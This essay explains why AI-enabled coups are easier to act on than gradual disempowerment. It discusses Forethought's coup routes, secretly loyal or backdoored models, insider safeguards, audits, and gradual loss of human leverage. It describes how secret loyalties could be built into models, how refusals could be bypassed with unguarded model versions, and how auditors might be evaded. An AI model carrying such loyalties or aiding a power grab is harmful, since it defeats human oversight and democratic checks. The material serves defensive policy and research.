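# Why AI-enabled coups became an easier problem to act on than gradual disempowerment

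## Two ways people could lose power to AI

AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment are two ways most people could lose their say over government, the economy and culture as AI takes over human work. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize state power illegitimately. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any coordinated bid for power. The founding text on each appeared in early 2025. Both texts start from much the same observation, that powerful institutions have always needed many people to run them, which has given ordinary people some leverage.

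Older writing on catastrophic AI risk mostly described AI systems themselves taking control quickly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), an academic critique of the gradual scenarios, treats them as a new class because they differ from that picture, and counts the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the conventional accounts. Neither of the 2025 accounts requires an AI system to turn on its makers.

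### Disempowerment without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, sets out the gradual account. It argues that societies keep institutions roughly in line with human wishes in two ways. People control some things openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second way is less obvious, and nobody designed it. Economies, states and cultures need people to take part and do the work, so they have to keep those people reasonably well served.

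In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes how AI could weaken governments' reasons to serve their citizens. Democratic governments exist to serve their citizens, but they also have a selfish reason to do so, because healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, it would lose that selfish reason. Elections could continue as before but have less and less influence on what the government does.

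Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour and thinking in one domain after another, so that institutions across society come to need people less. This weakens formal controls, such as voting, as well as the influence people have because institutions depend on them. Losses in the economy, culture and politics can reinforce one another until the loss of influence is effectively irreversible. None of this requires anyone to intend harm, since a company may replace staff with software just to cut its costs. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that even totalitarian states have needed human staff, so full replacement would remove a limit that applied to every past regime.

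Well-behaved AI would therefore not be enough. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says people could end up powerless, or even extinct, though developers had prevented AI systems from scheming against them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as "unintentional" and "multi-agent". In its account, capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose viable jobs, and they then cannot afford basic needs. This is narrower than the original argument, which concerns influence. People living on generous handouts could afford basic needs and still have no say in anything.

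### Coups without followers

The second account is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published with Forethought in April 2025. Their core claim is that even dictators rely on others. A ruler needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and one who loses enough of them loses power. Hadshar said in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many people to cooperate, which limits how crazy the project can be. She expects AI to remove this limit.

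Forethought describes three ways this could happen. In the most direct, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one person. In the second, someone deliberately gives a model a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. A chief executive could have each generation of AI systems build the same loyalty into the next, until systems that have it end up in the military. In the third, a few people keep the strongest AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, hacking or weapons design against everyone else.

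An invented scenario in the paper combines the three. In 2030 the US government centralises AI development under Dr Nathan Reeves. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers, whose own AI is weaker, don't detect this. The military deploys the systems, and when the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

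The scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which was well beyond anything available when the paper was written. Two of the three routes also require governments and armies to have deployed it. Forethought does not assume that a single developer leads the field, or that a whole army runs on AI. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, provided the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The argument also does not depend on whether developers learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose. If they do, they can make it serve one person. If they fail without noticing, a plotter might use the faulty systems anyway and lose power to them afterwards.

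Both accounts assume that being useful protects people. Readers debated this in the comments on Hadshar's notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, and one offered Norway as a counterexample. Oil made Norway rich without making it noticeably more authoritarian, the reader argued, so a wealthy democracy might keep sharing money its citizens didn't earn, and people who already have most of what they want have less reason to gamble on a coup. The reader conceded that this was only one case and that Norway's oil income is far below the 95% of national output in the thought experiment. Norway also still needs its citizens to work as nurses, soldiers and tax inspectors. Its example is some evidence that institutions can survive a change in the source of a country's income, but it doesn't show what happens when a country no longer needs its people's work.

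### Intent matters more than speed

Hadshar's notes suggest a better way to distinguish AI-enabled coups from gradual disempowerment than the difference in speed that their names imply. Her two-by-two grid sorts scenarios by who ends up with power, humans or AI systems, and by how they get it, through power-seeking or "emergently", as the net result of what many actors do. In an AI-enabled coup, humans gain power by seeking it, as AI systems do in the older story of AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment is emergent, and could leave power with either humans or AI systems, depending on whether some people keep control of the AI that displaces everyone else.

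Speed is a separate matter, and Hadshar thinks it the less important one. She gives examples of a slow plot and a fast accident, which fill the two corners that the names leave out:

| | Within months | Over many years |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody intends it | A project leader turns military AI systems on the government | Politicians follow a ten-year plan to slide a democracy into dictatorship |
| Nobody intends it | Competing companies deploy extremely persuasive AI before defences against it exist | AI replaces human participation one institution at a time |

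One reader objected that every system that survives must seek power in some sense, so the real distinction is time. Hadshar replied that the two distinctions fairly often coincide but are not the same. Under her test, a case counts as power-seeking if imagining some actor consciously trying to concentrate power is a good model of events. She admitted that the concept was messy and said she expected most real cases to be partly power-seeking and partly not. Her own example for 80,000 Hours is hard to classify because somebody clearly intends something, but no coup takes place. In it, executives of two fictional AI companies gain influence over a government council through thousands of small nudges from the AI advisers they supply. By 2035 they could seize the council outright, but they don't need to.

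Dangers at the emergent end already had a name, structural risk, which means danger that arises from incentives and competition among many actors rather than from one actor's fault or intent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the idea because analysts were sorting AI dangers into misuse and accidents. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. By their test, a danger is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would not much reduce it. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask what made an avalanche's slope so steep than what set the avalanche off. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, later developed the concept with tools from complex systems research.

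Gradual disempowerment meets the test easily. If one firm refused to automate, its competitors would still do so. Coups meet it only in part. Stopping Reeves would stop Reeves's coup, but the rivalry between states that pushes armies to deploy autonomous weapons in a hurry would remain, and so would the opportunity for someone else to attempt a coup. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give another example of a deliberate act with structural causes, from a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The crash looked like a plain technical failure until investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would look bad beside competitors' systems.

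Both a coup and gradual disempowerment can also lead to power concentration, in which a few people hold lasting control over everyone else, whether they seized it or it accrued to them. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how the United States could get there without a coup. In her scenario, elections continue, but political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, the candidate who offers the best handouts wins, and a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. A successful coup, on the other hand, might not concentrate power to this degree. 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so whoever captured one government could still be far from having that kind of control.

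Gradual disempowerment could also end in what Hadshar calls a power shift, where power stays spread among many actors but none of them is human. A safeguard that only checks whether power is too concentrated would not detect this.

### Seeing a problem, acting on it and solving it

Whether people respond to either danger depends partly on its legibility, meaning how easily company leaders, officials and funders can recognise the problem and tell whether it is still unsolved. This use of the term comes from the writer Wei Dai's November 2025 post *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which argued that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but may well release it while an obscure one does. Dai added that problems obscure to leaders tend to be obscure to researchers and funders too, who then neglect them. One reader of the post named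 gradual disempowerment as an example of an obscure problem. In autumn 2026, CBS News ran an article on it under the headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The headline also suggests that the problem is obscure, but it is weak evidence and concerns the public rather than officials.

Several readers doubted Dai's premise that leaders hold back when they see an unsolved problem. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with its chatbot, Grok.

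Tractability is how much a problem shrinks for a given amount of added work. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures it, under the name "solvability", by asking what fraction of a problem would go away if the resources devoted to it doubled. It is the middle term of a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

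The first term is the scale of the problem and the last is its neglectedness, since an extra dollar increases a small field's resources by a larger percentage. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives a rough range: doubling the resources might cut the damage by 10 to 100% for an easy problem, and by perhaps 1% for one where progress is slow.

Being actionable is a lower bar, because it requires only a known step that an identifiable person or body could take now, whether or not the step is effective. AI-enabled coups meet it because Forethought lists safeguards that specific developers or governments could carry out. For example, a company could decide this week to add a rule against assisting coups to its model spec, the document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. It is uncertain how much safer these safeguards would make anyone, and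 Forethought warns that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. Forethought still expects them to help, since no one person can cancel government oversight, for instance, and some leaders may only consider a coup if they see a clear opportunity.

80,000 Hours also distinguishes between the tractability of individual measures and that of the whole problem. Alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, "seem quite tractable", and so does internal security at AI companies. But so few people have tried anything that the tractability of power concentration as a whole is hard to judge, and it is unclear how much of the problem would remain if everyone adopted every measure on the list. Even a successful audit can leave in place the forces that make human workers dispensable.

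Gradual disempowerment is harder to act on today than AI-enabled coups because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. But the lack of a plan is only weak evidence that the problem is intractable, since it may just mean that few people have looked for one.

Crowding out, finally, means that one concern receives less money, staff or attention than it would have if another concern had not risen. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so a ranking or a budget alone cannot show that crowding out occurred. 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration among its "core problems" and gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities". Crowding out would produce a list like that, but so would a judgement that gradual disempowerment is less pressing or less well understood. Some people also work on both concerns. Hadshar co-wrote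 the paper on coups and now argues that wealth and the public's ability to understand events will matter a great deal too, so a grant that paid for her time would be hard to assign to just one concern.

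## The case for acting first on coups

Forethought argues that work on coups should start before AI can help anyone carry one out. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the abilities that matter for seizing power might all arrive around the same time. It is also hard to write rules that reliably prevent coups without making the systems much less useful, so companies and governments that waited for clear evidence of danger could run out of time. Davidson and his co-authors think early countermeasures could bring the risk down to very low levels.

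Forethought has no firm figure for the risk of a coup. When host Daniel Filan asked for one in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (August 2025), Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40%. He then wondered whether it should be higher, since company executives and heads of state have separate routes to power. An estimate this rough can't show that coups deserve attention before other dangers. The stronger argument is that Forethought can say who would stage a coup and how, and therefore what might stop them.

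### Who could exploit each risk factor

The paper's three routes to a coup depend on three risk factors: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access. Each one favours different people.

Heads of state and senior officers are well placed to get open singular loyalties because they already have the authority to give orders. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief would sound reasonable, and Davidson told AXRP that it might be completely legal under current US law. In one of Forethought's examples, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. This could happen before anyone is planning a coup. Company executives could do something similar in their own firms. If engineers ask for ethical limits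 on the AI replacing senior staff, management might say the limits would hurt productivity and settle for a system that follows any legal instruction.

A secret loyalty is more useful to somebody who has no right to command an army. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI developer, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. In April 2025 it judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. If obedient AI systems did that work instead, an executive would not have to rely on those people.

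Exclusive access benefits whoever runs the leading AI project, whether a company or a government. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall as costs rise, and to fall further if a government merges them for security reasons. The first developer to automate its research could also gain a large lead over the rest. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. A competitor four months behind would then have far less advanced AI. Access could also narrow within the project, for example if a company kept its most dangerous systems from ordinary employees while the chief executive demanded unmonitored use of them. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who diverted 1% of a project's computing power could have the equivalent of a million smart, hard-working people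 plotting to seize power.

### Getting from a path to a rule

Forethought then traces the ways in which somebody could turn these advantages into control of a country, and proposes eight candidate rules. Most of them block one particular path:

| Path to power | Who could take it | Candidate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI with a flawed command structure | A head of state or senior officer | No single person may control enough military AI systems to stage a coup |
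| Secret loyalties in military AI | Most likely an AI company executive | AI systems refuse to help anyone get round a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Most likely an AI company executive | Militaries use AI from several independent projects to design and build their systems |
| Hacking of military AI | Anyone with far better hacking AI than everyone else, such as a few senior officials | Defenders use powerful hacking AI to secure critical systems before its wide release |
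| A rapid, secret build-up of weapons | An executive, a head of state or a senior officer | Advanced weapons research needs substantial government oversight |
| A conventional coup, or an elected leader's gradual removal of checks | Mainly a head of state | Government AI must not serve partisan interests |
| Any of these | Anyone | AI systems follow the law and don't help others break it |
| Any of these | Anyone | Developers share general reasoning and strategy abilities widely |

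A head of state can use robots for a coup only if enough of them take orders from that one person. A military could therefore put small groups of robots under many officers, so that a general would still have to give orders through human subordinates. Or it could let large groups act together but require several senior officials to approve any orders to them, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones.

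How many robots are "enough" is a harder question. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. On AXRP, Davidson explained such cases with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In Singh's account, soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them side with whoever seems to be winning, and plotters mainly have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. A limit would have to be low to prevent a coup by so small a group, and nobody has yet worked out where to set it.

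### Following one plot from the company to the army

A coup that uses secretly loyal AI involves several institutions, and the proposals include a safeguard for each stage. Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company wants to control the army. The executive asks the company's AI research systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive.

Forethought wants developers to write into their model specs that research systems should refuse such requests, and to train the systems to do so. It also wants developers to log how people inside the company use AI and review the logs for signs of tampering. Someone could get around a refusal by using one of the versions that companies keep for research without the usual guardrails, so Forethought suggests creating these versions only case by case, for particular tests, and perhaps deleting them afterwards.

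If the executive finds a system that will cooperate, the next obstacle is the training process. Forethought recommends separation of duties, a standard security practice in which no one person controls every stage of a sensitive job. For example, one team would write the model spec, while others turned it into training data or trained the model. Reviewers would check new code, since a sophisticated secret loyalty might need unusual code that they could spot. Two people could still conspire, one to write the code and the other to approve it.

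These are insider safeguards, measures that stop people inside an AI developer, including its executives, from misusing or tampering with models. They differ from much of the security work AI companies already do, because a plot like this one depends on who can edit a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Davidson told AXRP that companies worry mostly about thieves copying the weights.

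Automation could also undo the separation of duties. Hundreds of people help to build a leading model, Davidson told 80,000 Hours, and some of them might notice and report an attempt to alter it. A company could keep some of that protection by automating one team at a time, maintaining barriers between teams, and having humans oversee each team's work. If all the AI systems doing the research report to the chief executive instead, formally dividing them into teams doesn't provide that protection.

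Once training ends, the company can compute a hash of the finished model's weights, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters them. In the procedure that Davidson and Filan worked out on AXRP, the company then tests the model in depth and deposits a copy somewhere secure, and the chips that run the model regularly check that it still matches the hash. This would catch a change made after the tests but not a loyalty that was already present, because the hash would be computed from the compromised model. The deposited copy is more useful against such a loyalty, since investigators could examine it years later with better methods and the executive couldn't delete it. Comparing the hashes matters here because the company might try to deposit a different model from the one it runs. Davidson admitted that there was still room for manoeuvre.

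Independent auditors would then look for any loyalty that the company missed or concealed. Forethought wants them to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code, its change history and the relevant logs. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, its own staff could run the deeper audit and outsiders could run a more limited one. Auditors might still fail if the company's AI is much better than theirs, and early tests on small models, discussed later, give some reason for concern.

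The last stage is the army, where buying from several suppliers would achieve little if they all used the same company's AI to design their products. Under the rule, the army would therefore use AI from several independent projects. Davidson told AXRP that even two projects might provide much of the benefit. They could train their models separately, check each other's for secret loyalties and share control of each robot, with one project's system operating it and the other's able to shut it down. Forethought also proposes an emergency off-switch that doesn't depend on any AI system's judgement.

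However, having several suppliers is weaker protection than it looks. Davidson also said a plotter might need only 10% of military systems if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. To stop the coup, the loyal systems from other suppliers would have to intervene, or at least be able to switch off the disloyal ones.

The order of these stages matters because an army that inspects its robots thoroughly when it buys them may be too late. AI systems that were already disloyal may have designed the robots to pass. Forethought concludes that the crucial time for prevention may come long before the military is involved. It also recommends that companies rehearse the whole attack by appointing a team to try to reach the unguarded models and insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. This would test whether the safeguards work together, which separate tests of each one can't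 do.

### What developers and governments would have to do

Beyond these security measures, Forethought advises AI developers to tell outsiders what their models can do, how the models are supposed to behave, and who is using how much computing power for what. This should include models that developers use only internally, because these would build their successors. Forethought also recommends that developers have strong independent boards, protect whistleblowers, and keep giving employees influence over AI development after AI could replace them.

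Sharing access needs more care, since a capability that one person could misuse may also be dangerous if everyone has it. Forethought suggests different access rules for different capabilities. Strategic advice should usually be available to the public. People who secure critical systems should get powerful hacking tools before anyone else. AI that can do AI research should be available to employees and auditors, who would need it to detect a sophisticated secret loyalty. Military capabilities should stay restricted, but more than one government body should oversee them.

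Governments should use purchasing terms, regulation and legislation to make developers adopt these measures. Both the executive and the legislature need their own technical experts, since a legislature that depends on the president's experts can't check the president very well. Governments should also adopt the rules on military and partisan use, and avoid merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks make it necessary. A merger might slow a dangerous race and make theft by foreign states harder, but it would leave no outside company with the skill to audit the project, and the army would have only one source of AI.

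Davidson was less categorical about this on AXRP. He said companies faced so few constraints at the time that a national project carefully designed to prevent coups might lower the risk. He still thought several regulated projects would be safer.

Forethought thinks model specs and the terms of contracts between AI companies and governments are especially tractable measures. The paper compares ways of setting rules by how hard they are to establish and to remove. Laws are hard on both counts, while a company's internal policies are easy on both. Developers control their own model specs, and they already use training and monitoring to make models refuse harmful requests. Contracts take more negotiation, but neither side can change one alone. A contract can limit how officials use the AI and also require the company to take precautions. Forethought thinks contracts could deal with a significant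 part of the risk.

Model specs are a reasonable place to start, but they aren't enough on their own, because whoever can add a rule quickly can usually delete it quickly. No one had settled the wording of the rules either. Davidson told AXRP that the paper's recommendations were "on a very high level" and left open exactly which rules AI should follow and which bodies should share access to it. He suggested that people begin drafting contracts.

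### Why powerful people might accept limits

The people best placed to stage a coup would also have to approve many of these safeguards. Forethought responds with the veil of ignorance, an idea from political philosophy in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold under them. A chief executive doesn't know whether the winner of a future power struggle will be a competitor, a general or the president. Even a very powerful person is more likely to be the victim of a coup than its leader, and so has reason to support rules that stop anyone from staging one. If enough leaders agree to such rules now, they can hold one another to them later.

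The argument gets weaker as the uncertainty goes away. A president who already commands a loyal robot army knows who would win. This is a reason to seek agreement early, and it also means an agreement without enforcement might not last until it is needed.

Limits on AI could also stop the opportunists Forethought describes. An unrestricted AI adviser might point out to a leader that seizing power is the best way to achieve their goals, and produce a plan with plausible deniability. Without such an adviser, some leaders might never form the intention to stage a coup, even if a determined plotter could get round the restriction.

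Davidson told AXRP that talk of coups can sound extreme and seem to accuse particular people, so in many settings he preferred the term "system integrity", meaning that a system does what its maker says it does and nobody has tampered with it. A company could treat this as a selling point, because an army would want AI that it could trust without having to trust the company's staff. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that AI companies work hard to prevent service failures because these cost them money immediately, but they doubt that commercial incentives alone will fund enough research into hidden tampering.

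### Where the authors see gaps

Forethought's reply to the worry that a leader could simply remove the safeguards is partly that doing so would be difficult. Other powerful people would lose influence if a company abolished its transparency rules or shared decision-making, and they could resist. A leader would also find it harder to justify scrapping a security measure that barely slows anyone down, which is a reason to make the measures efficient. These obstacles would not stop a leader whose opponents have already lost the power to object.

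The rule that AI should obey the law has gaps. Some acts that would help a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, may be legal, so developers need separate rules against them. The law may also be unclear when it matters most, for instance when a president and a court accuse each other of acting illegally.

Filan raised a different worry on AXRP, that AI might follow the law too faithfully. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally, and an automated army that strictly followed the law might make such a break impossible. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule could lock in too much. As one alternative, he suggested that AI systems could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. He added that governments can't really leave these questions open, because an automated army will have some answer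 to them built in.

Misuse can also be hard to recognise. Forethought points out that a plotter's requests may look like lobbying, and that someone looking for weaknesses in military software may intend to fix them. A model that sees only one session may be unable to tell the difference. Companies would have to compare many sessions and consider each user's job, which takes effort and creates a legal risk, because a court could demand the logs as evidence. If the safeguards slow down legitimate work too much, a company has a respectable reason to drop them, which a plotter inside the company could use as an excuse.

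### Turning secret loyalties into research tasks

In August 2025 Davidson told AXRP that very few people worked on detecting deliberately hidden loyalties, and that the first step was probably to write a research agenda. One appeared in May 2026. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the person or organisation that a model secretly serves its "principal". They argue that regulators, customers and the public can object to open loyalties, such as a line in a published model spec. Secret loyalties are meant to escape this scrutiny, so detecting them takes technical work.

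The existence of a principal also gives defenders something to look for. Only a limited number of people and states have the means and motive to arrange a secret loyalty, whereas a model that developed strange goals by accident could pursue almost anything. According to a summary of the work, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, testers could list likely principals and compare how the model behaves when their interests are at stake with how it behaves in matched situations that involve somebody else. The summary mentions a similar real case from July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, but it shows the kind of pattern that such a test might find.

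Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties by how often the loyalty is active and how much freedom the model has. Activity ranges from a single narrow trigger to a constant watch for opportunities, and freedom ranges from one fixed action to whatever the model judges would help its principal most. A model that inserts the same flaw into software whenever it sees a certain phrase is at the narrow end of both. The systems that Reeves relied on in Forethought's scenario would be near the broad end. Early experiments have produced narrow loyalties, but it is not known whether current methods can produce broad ones. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another post from May 2026, treats broad loyalties as the greatest concern.

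The agenda then divides the work into five lines of research:

- Build harmless test models with known loyalties, so that researchers have something to practise on.
- Measure how well existing detection methods work on those models.
- Find out which ways of installing a loyalty are practical.
- Check whether somebody could compromise the monitoring systems as well.
- Learn to detect a loyalty in a finished model and remove it, even without knowing what triggers it.

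These tasks are much more specific than a general instruction to audit models, so a research group can take one, run an experiment and report whether the method worked. But research on how to make secretly loyal models could also help people who want one. One of the agenda's authors suggested in the comments that researchers publish what they learn from test models without describing how they made them. That would reduce the danger but make the results harder for other researchers to check.

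Most of the agenda's advice for companies and governments is close to Forethought's. It says companies should check everyone's access to the training process, executives included, and test their models for loyalty to particular principals. It says governments should buy AI from several companies and not get their testing tools from the company whose AI they are testing.

Others have started to organise and staff the work. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* announces a new organisation that is hiring machine-learning researchers and may build auditing software for others to use. MATS, a research training programme, offers a stream on the subject led by two researchers, as described in its *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*. Both efforts are small, but they give people who want to work on the problem somewhere to apply.

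Banerjee and Aarne carry the same threat into US policy. They would secure the systems that developers use for training, check the training data, examine the finished models and monitor them in use, on the assumption that any one of these defences may fail. To support this they recommend four government actions:

- The intelligence agencies should test AI companies' security, while private specialists try to compromise the models.
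- The National Institute of Standards and Technology should write voluntary security guidance.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where companies and security agencies can exchange warnings.
- The government's advanced research agencies should hire three programme managers to start new research on detection, security and monitoring.

Their opening scenario concerns Chinese intelligence rather than an ambitious chief executive, which helps explain why secret loyalties are easier to raise with officials than coups in general. A government that doesn't want to discuss a coup by its own leaders still has good reason to keep foreign agents out of its AI, and many of the same defences work against a disloyal executive. But three of the four recommendations rely on executive-branch agencies, and the fourth probably would too, so they would do little to stop a president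 from openly making the government's AI loyal to one person.

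## The case that gradual disempowerment is neglected rather than hopeless

Forethought could propose a safeguard for each stage of a coup because each stage requires someone to do something that a rule could forbid. Gradual disempowerment involves no such sequence of acts. Kulveit and colleagues admit that they have no plan for stopping it, but they don't conclude that it can't be stopped, and they have published lists of work that others could start on.

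David Duvenaud and his co-authors on "Gradual Disempowerment" think the problem is very hard, but that people have put far too little work into it to know whether it is hopeless. Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a safety evaluation team at the AI company Anthropic. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he put the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%.

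### Why people could lose their leverage

People influence the economy partly by working. Comparative advantage is a standard economic reason to expect this to continue, since even someone who is worse than a machine at every task can do useful work at whatever they are least bad at. Duvenaud accepts that some jobs might survive for this reason. But he thinks companies would find people too slow and unreliable to include in machine-speed production, and that investors would stop paying for universities because automation gave better returns.

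The obvious defence is for people to own the AI systems, so that the profits go to them. Duvenaud wants legal mechanisms to guarantee people part of the surplus, but he doubts that ownership is enough. The English aristocracy had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and most of the new wealth still went to other people. The owners of an automated economy might be in a weaker position than the aristocrats, because they would not run or understand it and would rely on others to keep respecting their property rights. Duvenaud told Wiblin he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small income from that economy. He expects the worst pressure much later, if the machine economy grows until land or energy becomes scarce and keeping people alive starts to look wasteful.

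Duvenaud argues that democracy spread mainly because countries that educated their people and gave them a say built stronger economies and armies, and less because of moral progress. If AI did the work and the fighting, that advantage would disappear. People without jobs could still campaign for larger handouts, but if the budget were fixed, each group could gain only at another's expense. Duvenaud imagines 30 or 40% of the population with enough free time to block roads all day. He argues that a state that tolerated this would collapse, so any party in office would end up restricting protest.

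*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a future to rentier states, which live off natural resources rather than their citizens' work. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, its three examples, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments share a good deal of oil wealth with their citizens. These two countries still support the wider argument, because they show that people can be fairly comfortable and have very little say in how they are ruled.

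Culture is harder to describe in these terms. Until recently an idea could spread only if people repeated it, so it had to appeal to them in some way. Duvenaud expects AI systems to exchange more and more ideas with one another, which would remove that requirement. 80,000 Hours gives a more familiar example, in which media companies use AI to make increasingly addictive entertainment and the same techniques later shape how people vote. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on the cultural side of the problem, claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the only work it cites for this dates from 2014.

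### How one loss makes another harder to correct

Today, when one institution fails people, they can often use another to correct it. Workers whose employer mistreats them can vote for a government that will regulate the employer. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose several of these remedies at once.

Suppose AI replaces most of a country's workers, and they ask the government to support them by taxing AI companies. The government already gets most of its revenue from those companies, so it has a strong reason to keep them happy. The companies can also afford more lobbying. Voters get their news and advice from AI systems, which may leave them less sure what to ask for. If the government does little, companies automate more of the economy, and the workers have even less leverage the next time they ask.

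*Memetic Capture* instead starts the circle with culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Distorted values lead to worse politics, which weakens regulation of the economy, speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a reason why governments might not intervene. When an industry visibly collapses, officials rush to provide emergency relief, which distracts them from the slower loss of people's place in the economy. In this scenario, set around 2049, elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what AI systems recommend.

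How fast gradual disempowerment would happen depends on how tightly the economy, the state and culture are connected, which nobody has measured. The same connections could also help people recover. For example, voters alarmed by job losses could push for a political correction while politicians still needed their votes. The argument for acting early depends on such a recovery being possible.

### Every step can look sensible

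80,000 Hours describes how gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone behaving badly. A financial firm adopts an AI trading system that beats human traders, and its competitors have to follow. Politicians use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had a much better strategy. Officials discover that they no longer understand the systems running a public service well enough to change them. The early adopters benefit, and by the time anyone has reason to regret the change, it is hard to reverse.

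Voters could try to stop gradual disempowerment by electing candidates who promise to keep humans in charge. Duvenaud expects those candidates to find no workable way to slow automation, and to disappoint voters each time. In online comments on the paper, he also questioned how well intent separates gradual disempowerment from a power grab. He wrote that the slower events move, the harder it is to tell someone seizing power from someone trying not to fall behind. He asked whether starting a company or a political party should count as a power grab.

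Competition doesn't fully explain gradual disempowerment. Raymond Douglas, another of the paper's authors, wrote that some readers seemed to have taken it mainly as a claim about competitive pressure. Technology can also strengthen self-destructive urges with no competitive benefit to anyone, as some drugs do. Even a world government that controlled all economic competition would contain officials who flattered their superiors and bought votes. An agreement between companies or countries to slow down would therefore deal with only part of the problem.

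### What the paper proposes

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human control, and studying how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. Different people would have to carry out each response, and only some of the responses could start without further research.

| Response | Who would have to act | Could they start now? |
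|---|---|---|
| Track human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics, and identify warning signs | Researchers and statistical agencies | Research comes first, because nobody has settled what to measure |
| Require human oversight of AI decisions | Legislatures and regulators | Yes, for particular uses |
| Tax revenue from AI progressively | Legislatures | Yes, once they choose what to tax and how much |
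| Build cultural norms that support human agency | Schools, professions, media companies and the public | Yes, though no single body can bring it about |
| Make democratic processes more robust | Governments and legislatures | Partly, through trials of new procedures |
| Keep AI systems understandable to humans | AI developers | Partly, since the methods are incomplete |
| Develop AI delegates that represent people's interests | AI developers | Partly, but nobody knows how well they would work |
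| Work out how to align a whole society of people and AI systems | Researchers | Research only |

A parliament could pass an oversight rule or a tax next year, so some of these measures are actionable in the same sense as a new line in a model spec. But Kulveit and colleagues lack a reason to think the measures would be enough together, or would last. A country that requires human approval for decisions its competitors automate will be at a disadvantage. Douglas thinks red tape is "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term, provided somebody works out which rules are both useful and feasible.

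The token tax is a fairly concrete legislative proposal to tax the use of AI, measured in tokens, the small units of text that language models process. But it would also make governments more dependent on AI revenue, which weakens their reason to look after citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes passing the law while governments still have an incentive to pass it. For this to help in the long run, the law would also have to commit the money to citizens in a way that later governments would find hard to undo.

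### Why people change the subject

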